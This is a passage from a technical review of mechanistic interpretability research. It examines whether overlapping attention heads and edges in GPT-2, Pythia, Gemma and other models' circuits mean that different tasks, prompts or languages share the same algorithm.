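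Whether the two processes count as one algorithm depends on how abstractly we describe them. Both use a repetition to decide what to copy, but only the IOI process discards whatever occurs twice. Merullo and colleagues call the two processes remarkably similar, which is fair at the more abstract level.

### Making one circuit behave like the other

GPT-2 Medium always answers a Colored Objects prompt with one of the three listed colours, but it is wrong half the time. Its inhibition heads could suppress the wrong colours, but they spread their attention over all three colours and the answer to the worked example. Merullo and colleagues forced three inhibition heads and the negative mover to attend only to the two wrong colours, with attention split equally between them. Accuracy rose from 49.6% to 93.7%, and the model made no new mistakes.

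The increase in accuracy is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers had to know the right answer to pick out the wrong colours. The negative mover lowers the logit of whatever it attends to, so making it attend to two wrong answers was almost certain to help. That change alone raised accuracy to 78.1%.

Changing only the inhibition heads raised accuracy to 81.5%, apparently by the same route as in IOI. The movers attended less to the wrong colours, and their contribution to the right answer roughly tripled. This is good evidence that the link from inhibition heads to movers does the same thing whether the words are names or colours. But without this intervention, GPT-2 Medium doesn't use this part of the IOI procedure for colours, even though the two circuits share most of their heads.

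The two tasks' circuits overlap heavily in GPT-2 Medium, despite a different middle step, but the overlap shrinks in larger models. Merullo and colleagues listed the ten heads with the largest direct effects on the output for IOI and for Colored Objects. The lists shared five heads in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. The researchers ran only the last stage of the analysis on these models, and ten heads is less than 1% of the 1,200 in GPT-2 XL, so a head could easily matter for both tasks and make only one list. Of GPT-2 XL's top ten IOI heads, four were movers on both tasks and one was a negative mover on both. The final step could therefore be similar in both tasks even though the lists shared no heads.

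### Prompts that should break the algorithm

In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) instead kept the task and the model, GPT-2 small, and wrote prompts on which the algorithm attributed to the circuit should fail. Their DoubleIO prompts insert a remark such as "Mary was happy" before "John gave a drink to". Both names now occur twice, so an algorithm that discards every repeated name has no name left to output. TripleIO prompts mention Mary a third time.

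The model still favours "Mary". Its average lead over "John" on DoubleIO is 2.118 logits, which gives "Mary" about 89% of the two names' combined probability. On TripleIO, "Mary" gets about 77%. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, measured GPT-2 small's accuracy at 68.4% on prompts with almost the same structure as DoubleIO, compared with about 99% on ordinary IOI prompts. So the model gets noticeably worse but does not fail in the way the algorithm predicts.

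The odd result came from the isolated circuit, which did better than the model it was supposed to explain.

| | Ordinary IOI | DoubleIO | TripleIO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model's logit difference | 3.484 | 2.118 | 1.227 |
| Original circuit's logit difference | 3.119 | 2.722 | 3.174 |
| Original circuit's faithfulness | 0.895 | 1.285 | 2.586 |

Faithfulness here is the circuit's logit difference divided by the model's, so a perfect match would score 1. A score of 2.586 means the circuit's logit difference in favor of the right name was about 2.6 times the model's.

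Nainani and colleagues traced the excess to the way researchers isolate a circuit. They call the effect S2 hacking, after the usual label for the second mention of the subject, here the second "John". It works like this:

1. In ordinary IOI prompts, "John" is the only name that occurs twice. When Wang and colleagues searched for the circuit, the path from the second "John" into the duplicate token heads had a large effect, and the paths from other words did not. The circuit includes only the path from "John".
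2. To test the circuit on DoubleIO, researchers replace everything outside it with average values. This removes the path from the second "Mary", and with it the evidence that "Mary" occurs twice as well.
3. In the full model, duplicate token head 3.0 (layer 3, head 0) responds about equally to both repeated names. In the isolated circuit, it responds mainly to "John".
4. The imbalance passes through two induction heads to S-inhibition head 8.6. In the full model, this head divides its attention about evenly between the second "Mary" and the second "John". In the circuit, "John" gets more than twice as much.
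5. The name movers receive a strong signal to avoid "John" and little to make them avoid "Mary", so they copy "Mary".

"John" is the wrong answer in all of these prompts, and the ablation leaves "John" as the only repetition that the circuit can detect, which effectively reveals the right answer. But in the full model, the evidence about "Mary" also gets through. The model seems to handle this partly because some of its other S-inhibition heads, such as 7.3 and 7.9, still attend mostly to the second "John".

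### Identical heads, wrong algorithm

Nainani and colleagues repeated the path-patching search on the new prompts to see how the full model handles them. Both new circuits had the same 26 heads as the original and kept all 110 of its edges. The DoubleIO circuit added 10 edges and the TripleIO circuit added 20, giving edge overlaps of 92% and 85%. The extra edges carry the evidence that "Mary" is repeated too. With them included, faithfulness fell to a little under 0.8 for both kinds of prompt.

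Even the small difference in edges appears only because this method counts the same connection at two token positions as two edges. EAP-IG, as Hanna and colleagues use it, counts a connection between two components as one edge regardless of position, so it would probably have shown no difference.

Nainani and colleagues see these results as good news for the circuit. In their view, the heads keep their functions, and the circuit generalises well beyond the prompts that Wang and colleagues used to find it. They have decent evidence for this. In the full model, the name movers and S-inhibition heads with the largest effects on ordinary prompts also had the largest effects on the new ones, and no other head had a large enough effect to join them. (The finding that attention patterns in the isolated circuit barely changed is less impressive, since the ablation had shielded those heads from much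 of what was new.)

The same results count against the proposed algorithm, "discard any name that occurs twice." It led to the wrong prediction even though all the heads and nearly all the edges matched, and each head seemed to be doing its usual job. Roughly correct descriptions of every part therefore don't guarantee a correct description of the whole procedure.

GPT-2 small might use a single procedure for both ordinary and DoubleIO prompts, which the three steps summarise correctly only when one name is repeated. This is a simpler explanation than two separate algorithms. For example, the S-inhibition heads might weigh signals about both names against each other. If only "John" occurs twice, the result would look exactly like discarding "John".

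Nobody has established how the model chooses between the names when both occur twice. The order of the names matters, although it plays no part in the three steps. The model's logit difference on DoubleIO is 2.829 when "Mary" comes first in the sentence and 1.199 when "John" does. Nainani and colleagues point to head 2.2, a previous token head that attends about twice as much to whichever name comes first. That can't be the whole explanation, because in the original account of the circuit, extra attention from this head to "Mary" should strengthen the signal to suppress "Mary", yet the model does better when "Mary" comes first.

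### Trouble on ordinary prompts

Even on the kind of prompts used to find it, the isolated circuit can succeed where the full model fails. GPT-2 small gets slightly under 1% of ordinary IOI prompts wrong. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Wang and colleagues' circuit makes the same errors when everything outside it is set to average values. The circuit gave the model's answer on 99.5% of the prompts the model got right, but on only 15.2% of those the model got wrong. On the rest of the model's errors, its answer was the correct name.

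The parts that Wang and colleagues left out of the circuit include some that contribute to the model's errors. Restoring 63 of the omitted combinations of head and token position raised the share of errors that the circuit reproduced from 14% to 75% on a new set of prompts, with almost no loss on the prompts that the model answers correctly. Because the errors are so rare, they barely affect average faithfulness. The size of the gap depends on the type of ablation. When the ablation used values from other prompts instead of averages, the original circuit reproduced 41% of the errors but matched fewer of the correct answers.

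Rai and colleagues asked whether a circuit found on one version of a task works on another. They varied IOI by changing the order of the names, putting the sentence in the passive, adding a third person, or replacing names with labels such as "Person X". They compared 21 pairs of versions across three models, using EAP-IG circuits that contained 5% of each model's edges. In 3 pairs, each circuit worked on the other circuit's version. In 14, only one did, and in 4, neither did.

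They treat only the last group as strong evidence of different mechanisms, because a one-way failure may mean that one circuit contains most of the other. Even this evidence calls for some caution, because a circuit failed if it fell short of the target version's own circuit by more than sampling noise, which for IOI was only 3 to 10 percentage points of faithfulness. The test also counts only shortfalls as failures, so a circuit that scores too high passes. The original IOI circuit would pass such a test on DoubleIO because of S2 hacking.

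Overlap predicted these outcomes poorly. Across all four tasks that Rai and colleagues studied, the median edge IoU was 0.54 for pairs that transferred in both directions, 0.55 for pairs that transferred in only one, and 0.45 for pairs that transferred in neither.

A more direct approach is to look at what reaches a head on each prompt. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) developed ACC++, a method that identifies which earlier components caused a head to attend to a particular word, and through which directions in the residual stream. They call each combination of component and direction a signal. They traced circuits for ordinary IOI prompts with both name orders and 15 wordings.

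GPT-2 small's circuits fell into two clear groups, depending on which name came first. Name mover 9.9 was active and copied the right name in both groups, but the signals that determined which name it attended to pointed in partly opposite directions. When the subject comes first, as in "Jack and Kelly went to the garden", several heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a pair, and head 9.9 uses this cue to find the right name. If the order were reversed, that cue would pick out the wrong name, and the head relies instead on more general cues about sentence structure.

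A language model wrote the descriptions of these signals by summarising the texts in which each signal was strongest, and Franco and colleagues call the descriptions suggestive rather than conclusive. The two groups don't depend on the descriptions. They became easier to separate when Franco and colleagues compared edges instead of heads and MLP blocks, and easier still when they compared edges together with their directions. Someone who looked only at which heads were active could easily have missed that the model finds the name in two ways.

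### From English to Chinese

Translating a prompt replaces nearly every token without changing the task. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Same But Different*, translated IOI prompts into Chinese and tested BLOOM-560M, a small multilingual model, on both versions. The model gave the correct name a higher probability than the other name on every English prompt and on 95% of the Chinese ones.

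They first measured how often each attention head made a large contribution to the residual stream. Across heads, these frequencies had a correlation of 0.72 between English and Chinese IOI, and 0.48 between English IOI and an English task about verb tense. Changing the language therefore altered the use of heads less than changing the task did. However, there was only one comparison task, and 0.48 is high enough to suggest that some heads are active on almost anything.

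The evidence for a shared mechanism comes more from the roles of the heads. Zhang and colleagues ran path patching separately in each language, then applied the tests that Wang and colleagues had used to identify each class of head, such as checking whether the supposed duplicate token heads attend to earlier copies of a token in random sequences. Most of the important heads were the same in both languages and had the same roles.

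Zhang and colleagues used the verb-tense task to test a case where the two languages need different steps, this time in another small model, Qwen2-0.5B-instruct. After "Now I walk. Yesterday I also", English needs "walked", while a Chinese verb keeps the same form. Ablating the heads that copy the verb pushed the right verbs far down the model's ranking in both languages. Ablating the last few MLP blocks cut the share of English prompts with the right verb in first place from 58% to 18%, but the Chinese share only went from 25% to 24%. The model was poor at the Chinese task even before ablation, so this is a limited test, but it suggests that these methods can detect a step that only one language needs.

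The experiments on BLOOM don't show whether the shared heads carry the same information in both languages, because the researchers examined each language separately and did not patch a head's output from an English prompt into a Chinese one. Franco and colleagues studied another multilingual model, mGPT, in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese, and found that it used mostly the same heads and MLP blocks for all four. The signals between these components grouped first by the order of the names and then, within each group, by language. Spanish and Portuguese were the hardest to tell apart. At the level of the three steps, the algorithm looks the same in all four languages, but some of the signals that carry it out are specific to a language.

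Zhang and colleagues also compared two separately trained models, GPT-2 small and a Chinese-only compressed version of CPM-Generate. The two have the same architecture, but head 9.9 in one has no particular relation to head 9.9 in the other, so only the heads' roles can be compared. Both models had duplicate token heads, induction heads, S-inhibition heads and name movers, connected in much the same way. In the Chinese model, ablating the one S-inhibition head made the name movers promote both names instead of mainly the right one, as the IOI account predicts.

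The match was not complete. Zhang and colleagues found no negative name movers in the Chinese model. Instead, it has a head that reads the output of the duplicate token heads and lowers the logit of the repeated name without going through the S-inhibition head. Both models discard the repeated name, but this head gives the Chinese model an additional way to do it.

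## Can the same heads do different work in different tasks?

Changing the language or the model also changes the text, so a shared head that behaves differently may be receiving different information. Mohapatra and Bassett (2026), in *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, ran a cleaner experiment that kept the model and the facts in the prompt the same and changed only the question. They found that the same heads respond to different facts depending on the question. It is less clear how much those heads affect the answer.

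### One set of facts, two questions

Each prompt describes three points, A, B and C, and states whether each of three one-way links is present: A to B, B to C, and A to C. One question is whether there is a path from A to C through B. Another is whether A links directly to C. If the path exists but the direct link doesn't, the two questions have opposite answers, even though the rest of the prompt is the same.

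In each of five models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, Mohapatra and Bassett picked three attention heads at increasing depth (H1, H2 and H3) and one later point in the residual stream. They took two measurements at the last token before the answer.

The first, influence, is a head's effect on a later part of the network. They pushed the head's output two units up and then two units down along a fixed direction, where one unit is the standard deviation of the output along that direction, and recorded how far the later part moved:

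$$I_{ij} = \frac{z_j^+ - z_j^-}{2\delta}, \qquad \delta = 2$$

Here *z_j* is the position of the later part *j* after an upward or downward push on head *i*. Everything between *i* and *j* runs as normal, so the influence of *i* on *j* includes indirect routes.

Importance is a head's effect on the answer. It is the drop in the model's margin *m* (the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the wrong one) when the head's output takes its average value:

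$$P_i = m - m_i^{\text{replace}}$$

In Falcon-H1-1.5B, the path question and the direct-link question involve the same heads, but H1's influence differs between them in ways a list of heads would not show. Switching from the path question to the direct-link question raised H1's influence on H3 from 0.0107 to 0.0238 and lowered its influence on the later residual stream from 0.0446 to 0.0346.

Mohapatra and Bassett also report that the overall pattern of influence changed more between tasks than the pattern of importance did, but the evidence for this is weak. The residual-stream point dominates the importance scores so much that the heads' scores could change a lot without altering the overall pattern. When they compared only the three heads, the difference was not statistically reliable in any of the four models. In Gemma-2-9B, the influences among the heads kept almost exactly the same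 proportions in both tasks.

### Switching the question from inside

A second experiment, in Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B, gives much better evidence. Its prompts number the three facts and ask either "Is the edge in Fact 1 present?" or the same question about Fact 2. Mohapatra and Bassett ran both versions of each reference prompt and averaged the difference in the residual stream before layer 12. They used only prompts where both questions have the same answer, so that the difference would capture which fact to read rather than what to answer.

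They then added this difference to the residual stream on new prompts with a question about Fact 1, and subtracted it on prompts with a question about Fact 2, without changing the text or the weights. On all 512 prompts per model where the two questions have opposite answers, the model answered the question about the other fact. On another 512 where the answers agree, it still gave the right answer, so the edit wasn't simply flipping the output. Random edits of the same size didn't change any answers.

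To see what the edit did to a head, they changed one fact at a time and measured the squared change in the head's output. A fact's response share is the squared change it causes divided by the total for all three facts. The table covers prompts that ask about Fact 1.

| Model and head | Rise in Fact 2's share | Response to Fact 1, before and after | Response to Fact 2, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
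| Gemma, H2 | 78.9 points | 81.6 → 8.4 | 6.5 → 83.5 |
| Gemma, H3 | 97.1 points | 16.4 → 0.1 | 0.2 → 16.7 |
| Qwen, H2 | 68.7 points | 23.4 → 2.9 | 3.8 → 22.7 |
| Qwen, H3 | 91.8 points | 63.4 → 2.1 | 1.6 → 66.3 |

So a head with fixed weights can switch almost completely from one fact to another on the same text, which is very direct evidence that its role can change.

The last two columns also allow a less dramatic reading. After the edit, Gemma's H3 responded to Fact 2 almost exactly as strongly as it had responded to Fact 1 before, as would a head that signals "the fact in question is present". Mohapatra and Bassett had also selected these heads partly because their outputs differed between prompts with true and false answers, and a head that tracks the answer will respond to whichever fact determines it. However, heads outside the selected group also switched. On a scale where 1 is a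 complete switch, the median head in the last nine layers scored 0.93 in Gemma and 0.85 in Qwen.

### How much do the switched heads contribute?

If H2 and H3 drive the new answer, restoring their old outputs should bring back the old answer. Mohapatra and Bassett left the edit in place and restored each head's unedited output, one head at a time. In Gemma, restoring H2 recovered 1.1% of the shift in the answer's logit margin, and restoring H3 recovered 1.6%. In Qwen, the figures were 0.6% and 1.4%.

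The effects may be this small because dozens of other heads carry the new answer, so restoring one head makes little difference. Other heads may compensate, as the backup name movers do in the IOI circuit. Or H2 and H3 may mostly reflect a choice that earlier components have already made. Restoring heads one at a time can't separate these explanations, and it doesn't show whether the change in these two heads contributes much to the change in the answer.

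A related test suggests that the computation is spread over many components. When Mohapatra and Bassett altered a fact inside the model, the answer shifted far more if the question depended on that fact. Restoring a whole stretch of the later residual stream, instead of a single head, removed about half of this extra shift in Gemma and nearly all of it in Qwen.

They also tested whether the connection from H2 to H3 changes with the task. For each prompt, they changed H2 slightly, recorded how H3 changed, and built a linear map from H2's changes to H3's, once with the edit and once without. They then gave H2 a new output, taken from a prompt with one fact changed, and used the maps to predict H3's response. The map for the matching condition had 53.6% less squared error than the average of the two maps in Gemma, and 5.0% less in Qwen.

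The Gemma result is convincing because the matching map's error was only 18% of the error from predicting that H3 would not move. In Qwen the figure was 81%, so the maps hardly described the connection, and an improvement of 5% means little. Even in Gemma, each map was measured on the same prompt it was used for, and Mohapatra and Bassett leave open whether the maps would work on new prompts.

### How fixed weights can do different things

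The heads' weights never changed in these experiments, so the new behaviour must come from their inputs. Suppose a head compares its query with a label on each fact. If the query contains "1", Fact 1 might score 4 and Fact 2 might score 0, which gives Fact 1 about 98% of the attention the two share. If an earlier component writes "2" into the query instead, the percentages swap, and the head runs the same calculation on Fact 2.

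Mohapatra and Bassett measured the heads' outputs, which would look the same whether H3 selected the fact itself or passed on a fact that an earlier component had selected. In both cases, the difference between the tasks starts upstream of the shared head.

A head's effect can also change when its output stays the same. For example, suppose a neuron computes max(0, *a* + *b* − 1). Raising *a* from 0 to 1 raises the neuron's output from 0 to 1 if *b* is 1, but does nothing if *b* is 0. A head that supplies *a* therefore has a large effect in contexts where *b* is 1 and none where *b* is 0.

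To look for this kind of dependence, Mohapatra and Bassett fine-tuned versions of Gemma and Qwen on graph questions and asked the models whether two links were both present. They added the same change to H2, targeting one link, both when the other link was present and when it was absent. When the other link was present, the targeted link decided the answer, and H3's mean squared response was 1.40 times as large in Gemma and 1.53 times as large in Qwen as when it was absent. But after they subtracted the effect of random changes, Gemma showed the expected difference for only one of the two links, and a small difference in the opposite direction for the other.

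### Heads that name the task

Some heads produce human-readable outputs that differ between tasks. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied these heads in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, mainly using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They used the logit lens, which applies the model's final conversion into logits to a single head's output to list the words that output would promote by itself.

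Head 25 in layer 16 promotes "cities" rather than "Tokyo" when the prompt is "The capital city of Japan is". It does the same for "England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:", which doesn't contain the word "city". But it promotes "companies" when the prompt is "The company that produces Mini E is". Yang and colleagues call such heads lexical task heads, because their outputs describe the task in words. Other heads then retrieve the answer.

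Across 17 tasks, an average of 73% of a task's lexical task heads were the same whether the prompt gave an instruction or examples. The shared heads also had matching outputs, but the definition partly guarantees this. A head counts as a lexical task head only if its top ten words include one from a list of words for the task, so a head that qualifies under both prompt styles must output words related to the same task in both. The threshold is also low, since a head has to meet this criterion on only 10% of the prompts in a given style.

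Activation patching gives better evidence that the outputs match. Yang and colleagues averaged the heads' outputs over many prompts in one style, scaled up the averages, and inserted them into bare prompts such as "Japan:" that the model had answered wrongly. Accuracy rose by similar amounts whether the averages came from instructions or examples. Averages from a related task, such as naming a country's currency, did not have the same effect, although related tasks share many of these heads. The same heads' outputs were therefore interchangeable between prompt styles but not between tasks.

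These heads don't account for the whole computation. Depending on the task, they explained between 10% and 90% of the model's performance.

A list of shared heads also leaves out how active each head is. In one test, the prompt was "Siri: Apple; Hwasong-6: North Korea; Bluesmobile:", and the intended task was to name the company that makes the product. The second example could equally well be about the product's country, and the model answered "America" instead of "Dodge". Prompts with such ambiguous examples activated the heads for the intended task less strongly and the heads for the country task more strongly. Two prompts could therefore activate the same heads to different degrees and produce different answers.

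### Can one circuit's heads replace another's?

Tang and colleagues tested interchangeability more directly by comparing CodeLlama-13B's circuits for descriptions ("the peach is in Box 1") and additions ("put the watch into Box 1"). The table lists the four groups of heads in order, starting with the group closest to the output.

| Group | Contribution | Heads in the description circuit | Heads in the addition circuit |
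|---|---|---|---|
| A | Attends to the object and raises its logit | 45 | 37 |
| B | Attends to the box number in the question and passes on the object's position | 26 | 20 |
| C | Attends to the earlier mention of that box and passes on the position | 25 | 40 |
| D | Picks up the object's position from the phrase that mentions it | 10 | 21 |

The circuits shared the most heads in group A and very few in C and D. To compare the groups' functions, Tang and colleagues replaced one group in a circuit with the corresponding group from the other circuit. They set every head outside this hybrid circuit to its average output. The box in question held two objects, one from a description and one from an addition, so they checked how often the right object was among the model's two most likely next words.

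Group D did best, even though the two circuits use its heads at different places in the text. Ranking the groups by shared heads would have put A first.

Group A's lower score doesn't mean that its shared heads do different work in different tasks. The test swaps whole groups, so the lower score may come from the heads that the circuits don't share. A swap is also less informative if the circuit barely depends on the group, because almost any replacement would work.

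Tang and colleagues' second test compared the signals that pass between groups. They shuffled the sentences of a prompt and replaced its objects, then copied the residual stream at the last token into the original prompt. Copying it in the middle layers made the model name whichever original object stood at the position copied from the shuffled prompt, so the signal was a position, not the name of an object.

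Next, they looked for the smallest subspace that could carry this signal. They split the residual stream into its principal components, the directions along which it varies most, and trained a mask to keep or discard each one. A mask trained on objects from the descriptions worked about equally well for added objects, and vice versa. The two circuits send positions in the same format, even though many of their heads differ. The signals that group A uses to retrieve the object itself also matched in this way, which makes it less likely that A works differently in the two circuits.

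The results were only partly the same in a smaller model, Gemma-2-2B. Group D again had little overlap and was highly interchangeable, but groups A and B, which had heavy overlap, were highly interchangeable too. Only group C was a poor substitute. Overlap was therefore a reasonable guide to interchangeability for three of the four groups in Gemma, but a bad one for group D in both models.

### Several features in one head

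A single function applied to different inputs could explain most of the role changes described so far. But a head can also have several unrelated functions. Its output is a vector with dozens of dimensions, and different directions can carry different features, so two tasks may use the same head but rely on unrelated functions within it.

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for attention heads that do more than one thing in GPT-2 small. They trained a sparse autoencoder on each attention layer, found the ten features that depended most on each head, and inspected them by hand. All ten were closely related in only 14 of the model's 144 heads. They estimate that about 90% of the heads do at least two different things.

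This estimate relies on human judgement about which features are related, and on an autoencoder that may have missed some features or produced spurious ones. Kissane and colleagues therefore checked one head by ablation. Head 10.2 seemed to copy digits, as in "Image 2/8 … Image 5/8", and to complete the random-looking strings at the end of web addresses. Ablating it did more damage on each task than ablating any other head in its layer. A comparison of the circuits for the two tasks would count head 10.2 as shared, making the circuits look more alike than they are.

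The same study helps explain what the induction heads' signal about the first "John" contains in the IOI circuit, which Wang and colleagues had left open. Kissane and colleagues found three features in layer 5 that mattered for this signal. All three were active on repeated words that had earlier stood just before or after "and", which suggested that the signal records which side of "and" the name was on.

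To test the idea, they replaced the names and added filler text, but kept the repeated name on the same side of "and". When they inserted the resulting outputs of layers 5 and 6 at the second "John", the model kept 93% of its logit difference. When they changed only "and" to "alongside", it kept 43%. Induction heads usually help continue a repeated sequence, and a signal about sides of "and" would not help with that. The induction heads may attend in the same way on both tasks, but the later heads use different information from them.

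*Beyond Components* (Ahmad, Joshi and Modi, 2025) split GPT-2 small's components by applying singular value decomposition to their weights. This method rewrites a matrix as a sum of simple parts that each read from one direction and write to another. Keeping about 9% of these parts gave an accuracy of 0.70 on indirect object identification (IOI), compared with 0.79 for the full model. In name mover head 9.6, one part separated names from verbs, another responded strongly to names, and a third responded to the first token of any text.

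Ahmad and colleagues call these functions independent, which seems too strong for the first two. A head that copies names has to distinguish them from other words, so both functions may be parts of one job. The researchers also acknowledge that they haven't established what each direction causes. Their method still offers a better unit of comparison, since two tasks that use head 9.6 through different directions would no longer count as sharing it.

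Heads that serve several functions may be a bigger problem in small models. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) reports that smaller models tend to encode more relations, such as a country's capital, in a single head. Shared heads in GPT-2 small could therefore be unusually weak evidence of a shared computation.

### One operation on different content?

A defender of overlap can reply that most of these heads do the same work in both tasks. A mover head that copies names in IOI and colours in Colored Objects performs the same operation on different content. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes several such general operations, including copying a word, suppressing a copy, and moving to the next item in a sequence.

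*From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) supports this reply. It studies the heads behind language models' tendency to reuse material from the prompt. Searches on different relations found different sets of heads, but the sets repeatedly shared a core that also worked for other kinds of relation. The paper interprets this as different uses of one general mechanism.

The reply is good when the general description predicts what a head will do on a new task. "Copies the word it attends to" passes this test for the mover heads. "Carries whether the requested fact is present" fits H3 in Gemma, and "names the kind of answer required" fits the head that writes "cities" and "companies". These heads count as doing different work in different tasks only if the description of their work includes the specific content they handle.

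But two circuits can share an operation without sharing an algorithm, just as two programs can both use a copy command but differ in how they decide what to copy. In IOI, earlier heads steer the movers away from a repeated name, while in Colored Objects they steer them towards the colour of the object in the question. The reply holds for the movers, which may do the same work in both tasks, but it doesn't extend to the rest of the circuit.

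Many heads may not have a single main operation. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) classified where all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B direct their attention, excluding the attention that goes to a few default tokens when nothing else is relevant. For the median head, the most common operation covered less than a quarter of the remaining attention. This is partly because of how the categories were drawn. One of them is "9 to 16 tokens back", so a head that simply attends to recent text could be counted as mixing several operations.

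Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) present a harder case for the reply in *Successor Heads*, a study of heads that turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" and "first" into "second". They took the strongest such head in Pythia-1.4B and looked at where it helped the model predict ordinary text. Its most common use was finding the next item in a sequence. It also promoted items further along, such as "third" after "first", which fits the same operation because the head's weights generally favour later items over earlier ones.

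The head also produced acronyms, promoting "GS" after "Generalized Single Step Single Solve (". Describing the head as copying or moving along a sequence would not predict this. A description broad enough to cover both uses, such as "outputs something related to the word it attends to", would fit almost any attention head.

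## Can circuits that share little perform the same computation?

Shared heads can do different work in different tasks. Two circuits can also carry out the same procedure with few edges in common. Sometimes the overlap is low only because of how researchers search for circuits.

Wang and colleagues' toy case of two identical subcircuits shows how this can happen. ACDC deletes whichever subcircuit it tests first, because the other still produces the answer, and then keeps the other. Two runs on the same network that test the subcircuits in opposite orders therefore return circuits with no overlap.

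Low overlap can have other causes. Bayat Makou and colleagues distinguish three: the search may be unstable and keep different marginal edges on each run, the mechanism may have more edges than it needs, or the network may have several independent routes. They found direct evidence of unstable searches and of interchangeable sets of edges, but not of independent routes.

### Copying rare and common words

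In Bayat Makou and colleagues' copying task, a prompt contains five words, a target word, ten unrelated words, and then the first five words again. The model should continue with the target, whichever words appear. In four conditions, the words came from a single band, defined by how common they are in the training data, and the bands were matched for word length. In the control condition, they came from all four bands. The researchers ran ACDC three times per condition in each of five Pythia models (a family of open language models), with new prompts each time, which produced the 75 circuits.

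| Model | Edge IoU, same band | Edge IoU, different bands | Accuracy on own band | Accuracy on other bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.80 | 0.76 | 42% | 39% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.59 | 0.56 | 92% | 90% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.45 | 0.43 | 96% | 95% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.48 | 0.47 | 93% | 90% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.39 | 0.37 | 88% | 86% |

The band only slightly affected which edges ACDC kept. In the largest model, circuits for different bands had an IoU of 0.37, while circuits from repeated searches on the same band had an IoU of 0.39. A researcher who ran the search once per band would see only 0.37 and could easily mistake it for evidence of separate mechanisms.

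The average accuracies obscure an imbalance between rarer and more common words. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits for the two rarer bands were 92% accurate on the more common words, but circuits for the two more common bands were only 72% accurate on the rarer words. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to size, because the circuits for rarer words were larger. Results from a second task, subject–verb agreement, support that explanation, because there the circuits for rarer words were not consistently larger and the imbalance reversed in four of the five models.

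The full models process rare words somewhat differently than common ones. The logit lens showed that their predictions settled 78% to 90% of the way through the layers for rare words, and 61% to 72% of the way for common ones. The computation is therefore the same only at the level of "find the earlier occurrence and copy what followed".

### What do the differing edges do?

The edges shared by the circuits for all five conditions recovered, on their own, 71% of the full circuit's accuracy in Pythia-70M but only 14% in Pythia-1.4B. Bayat Makou and colleagues then kept every edge found in at least three of the five conditions, which closed at least 99% of the remaining gap in all the models above 70M. One common circuit would therefore be enough for every condition, although the searches didn't all find it.

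Even the stricter core contained most of the previous-token heads and induction heads expected in a copying circuit. In Pythia-1.4B, it included all 25 heads that attended from the end of the prompt to the answer, as induction heads do.

If the other edges were specialised, adding one band's edges to the strict core should help that band the most. They helped the other bands 81% to 97% as much. This is weak evidence against specialisation, because the added edges probably included many that several bands share, which would help those bands too. In every model, adding the edges closed the whole gap between the strict core and the full circuit for the band itself, yet Bayat Makou and colleagues also report that edges found in only one condition add almost nothing. Running whole circuits on other bands, as in the table, is a safer test.

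A band's own edges had a small but statistically reliable advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute it to the ablation method, because it disappeared when they replaced the excluded values with zeros. But in the three largest models, using zeros reduced accuracy so much that hardly any advantage could appear. When they used averages instead, the advantage in those models was 5 to 7 points, though it varied too much to be statistically reliable. The transfer test had an 80% chance of detecting an advantage of 1.3 to 2.6 points, depending on the model, so it could have missed smaller ones. Some specialisation therefore remains possible.

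They also replaced the residual stream at the last word with its value on a prompt from another band. In models with more than 70M parameters, this produced the other prompt's answer at least 94% of the time, about as often as swaps within a band did. But these results come from the layer where swapping worked best, which was close to the output in most models (layer 23 of 24 in Pythia-410M), so the model may already have found the answer by then. The swap is good evidence that the model stores answers in the same format across bands, but weaker evidence about how it finds them.

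Small transformers trained to copy under one cue and answer from memory under another give an idea of how much circuits overlap when the computations differ. Circuits found in repeated searches on one rule had an IoU of 0.79, compared with 0.21 for circuits found on different rules, and the edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. This was an easy case, though, because copying depended on attention heads and memory on MLP blocks. Two copying procedures that used the same kinds of component would be harder to tell apart.

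### Restoring edges that the search removed

How researchers run a circuit can also hide differences. An edge-level test keeps only the circuit's own edges. A source-level test keeps every outgoing edge of any component that has at least one outgoing edge in the circuit. If a circuit included 3 of an attention head's 200 outgoing edges, a source-level test would also keep the other 197.

Bayat Makou and colleagues ran the strict core at both edge level and source level. In Pythia-1.4B, its accuracy was 12% at edge level and about 97% at source level, an increase of 85 points. In Pythia-70M, its accuracy was 22 points higher at source level.

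A source-level test can make an incomplete circuit look complete, and it can also erase the differences between the circuits being compared. Two circuits that use the same components but entirely different edges become the same graph in this test, so they must get the same score.

### Circuits that avoid each other

The low overlaps in the copying task were accidental. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, tried to produce low overlap on purpose. Their search gives every edge *e* an adjustable score *l_e*. It trains these scores to find a small circuit that does the task with everything else set to zero, while the rest of the network fails at it. After finding one circuit *R*, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its edges:

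$$L = L_{\text{fidelity}} + \lambda_s L_{\text{sparsity}} + \lambda_c L_{\text{complete}} + \frac{\lambda_o}{|E|}\sum_{e \in R} \sigma(l_e)$$

Here *σ(l_e)* is a number between 0 and 1 that rises as the search favours keeping the edge, *|E|* is the total number of edges, and each *λ* sets the weight of one goal.

For IOI in GPT-2 small, this produced circuits of 1,158 and 1,289 edges that both chose the right name on every prompt. They shared 96 edges, for an IoU of 4.1%. Without the penalty, two searches from different random starting points produced circuits with an IoU of 18.5%. On eight other tasks, most of them grammatical, pairs of circuits had IoUs of 5% to 11% and accuracies above 91%.

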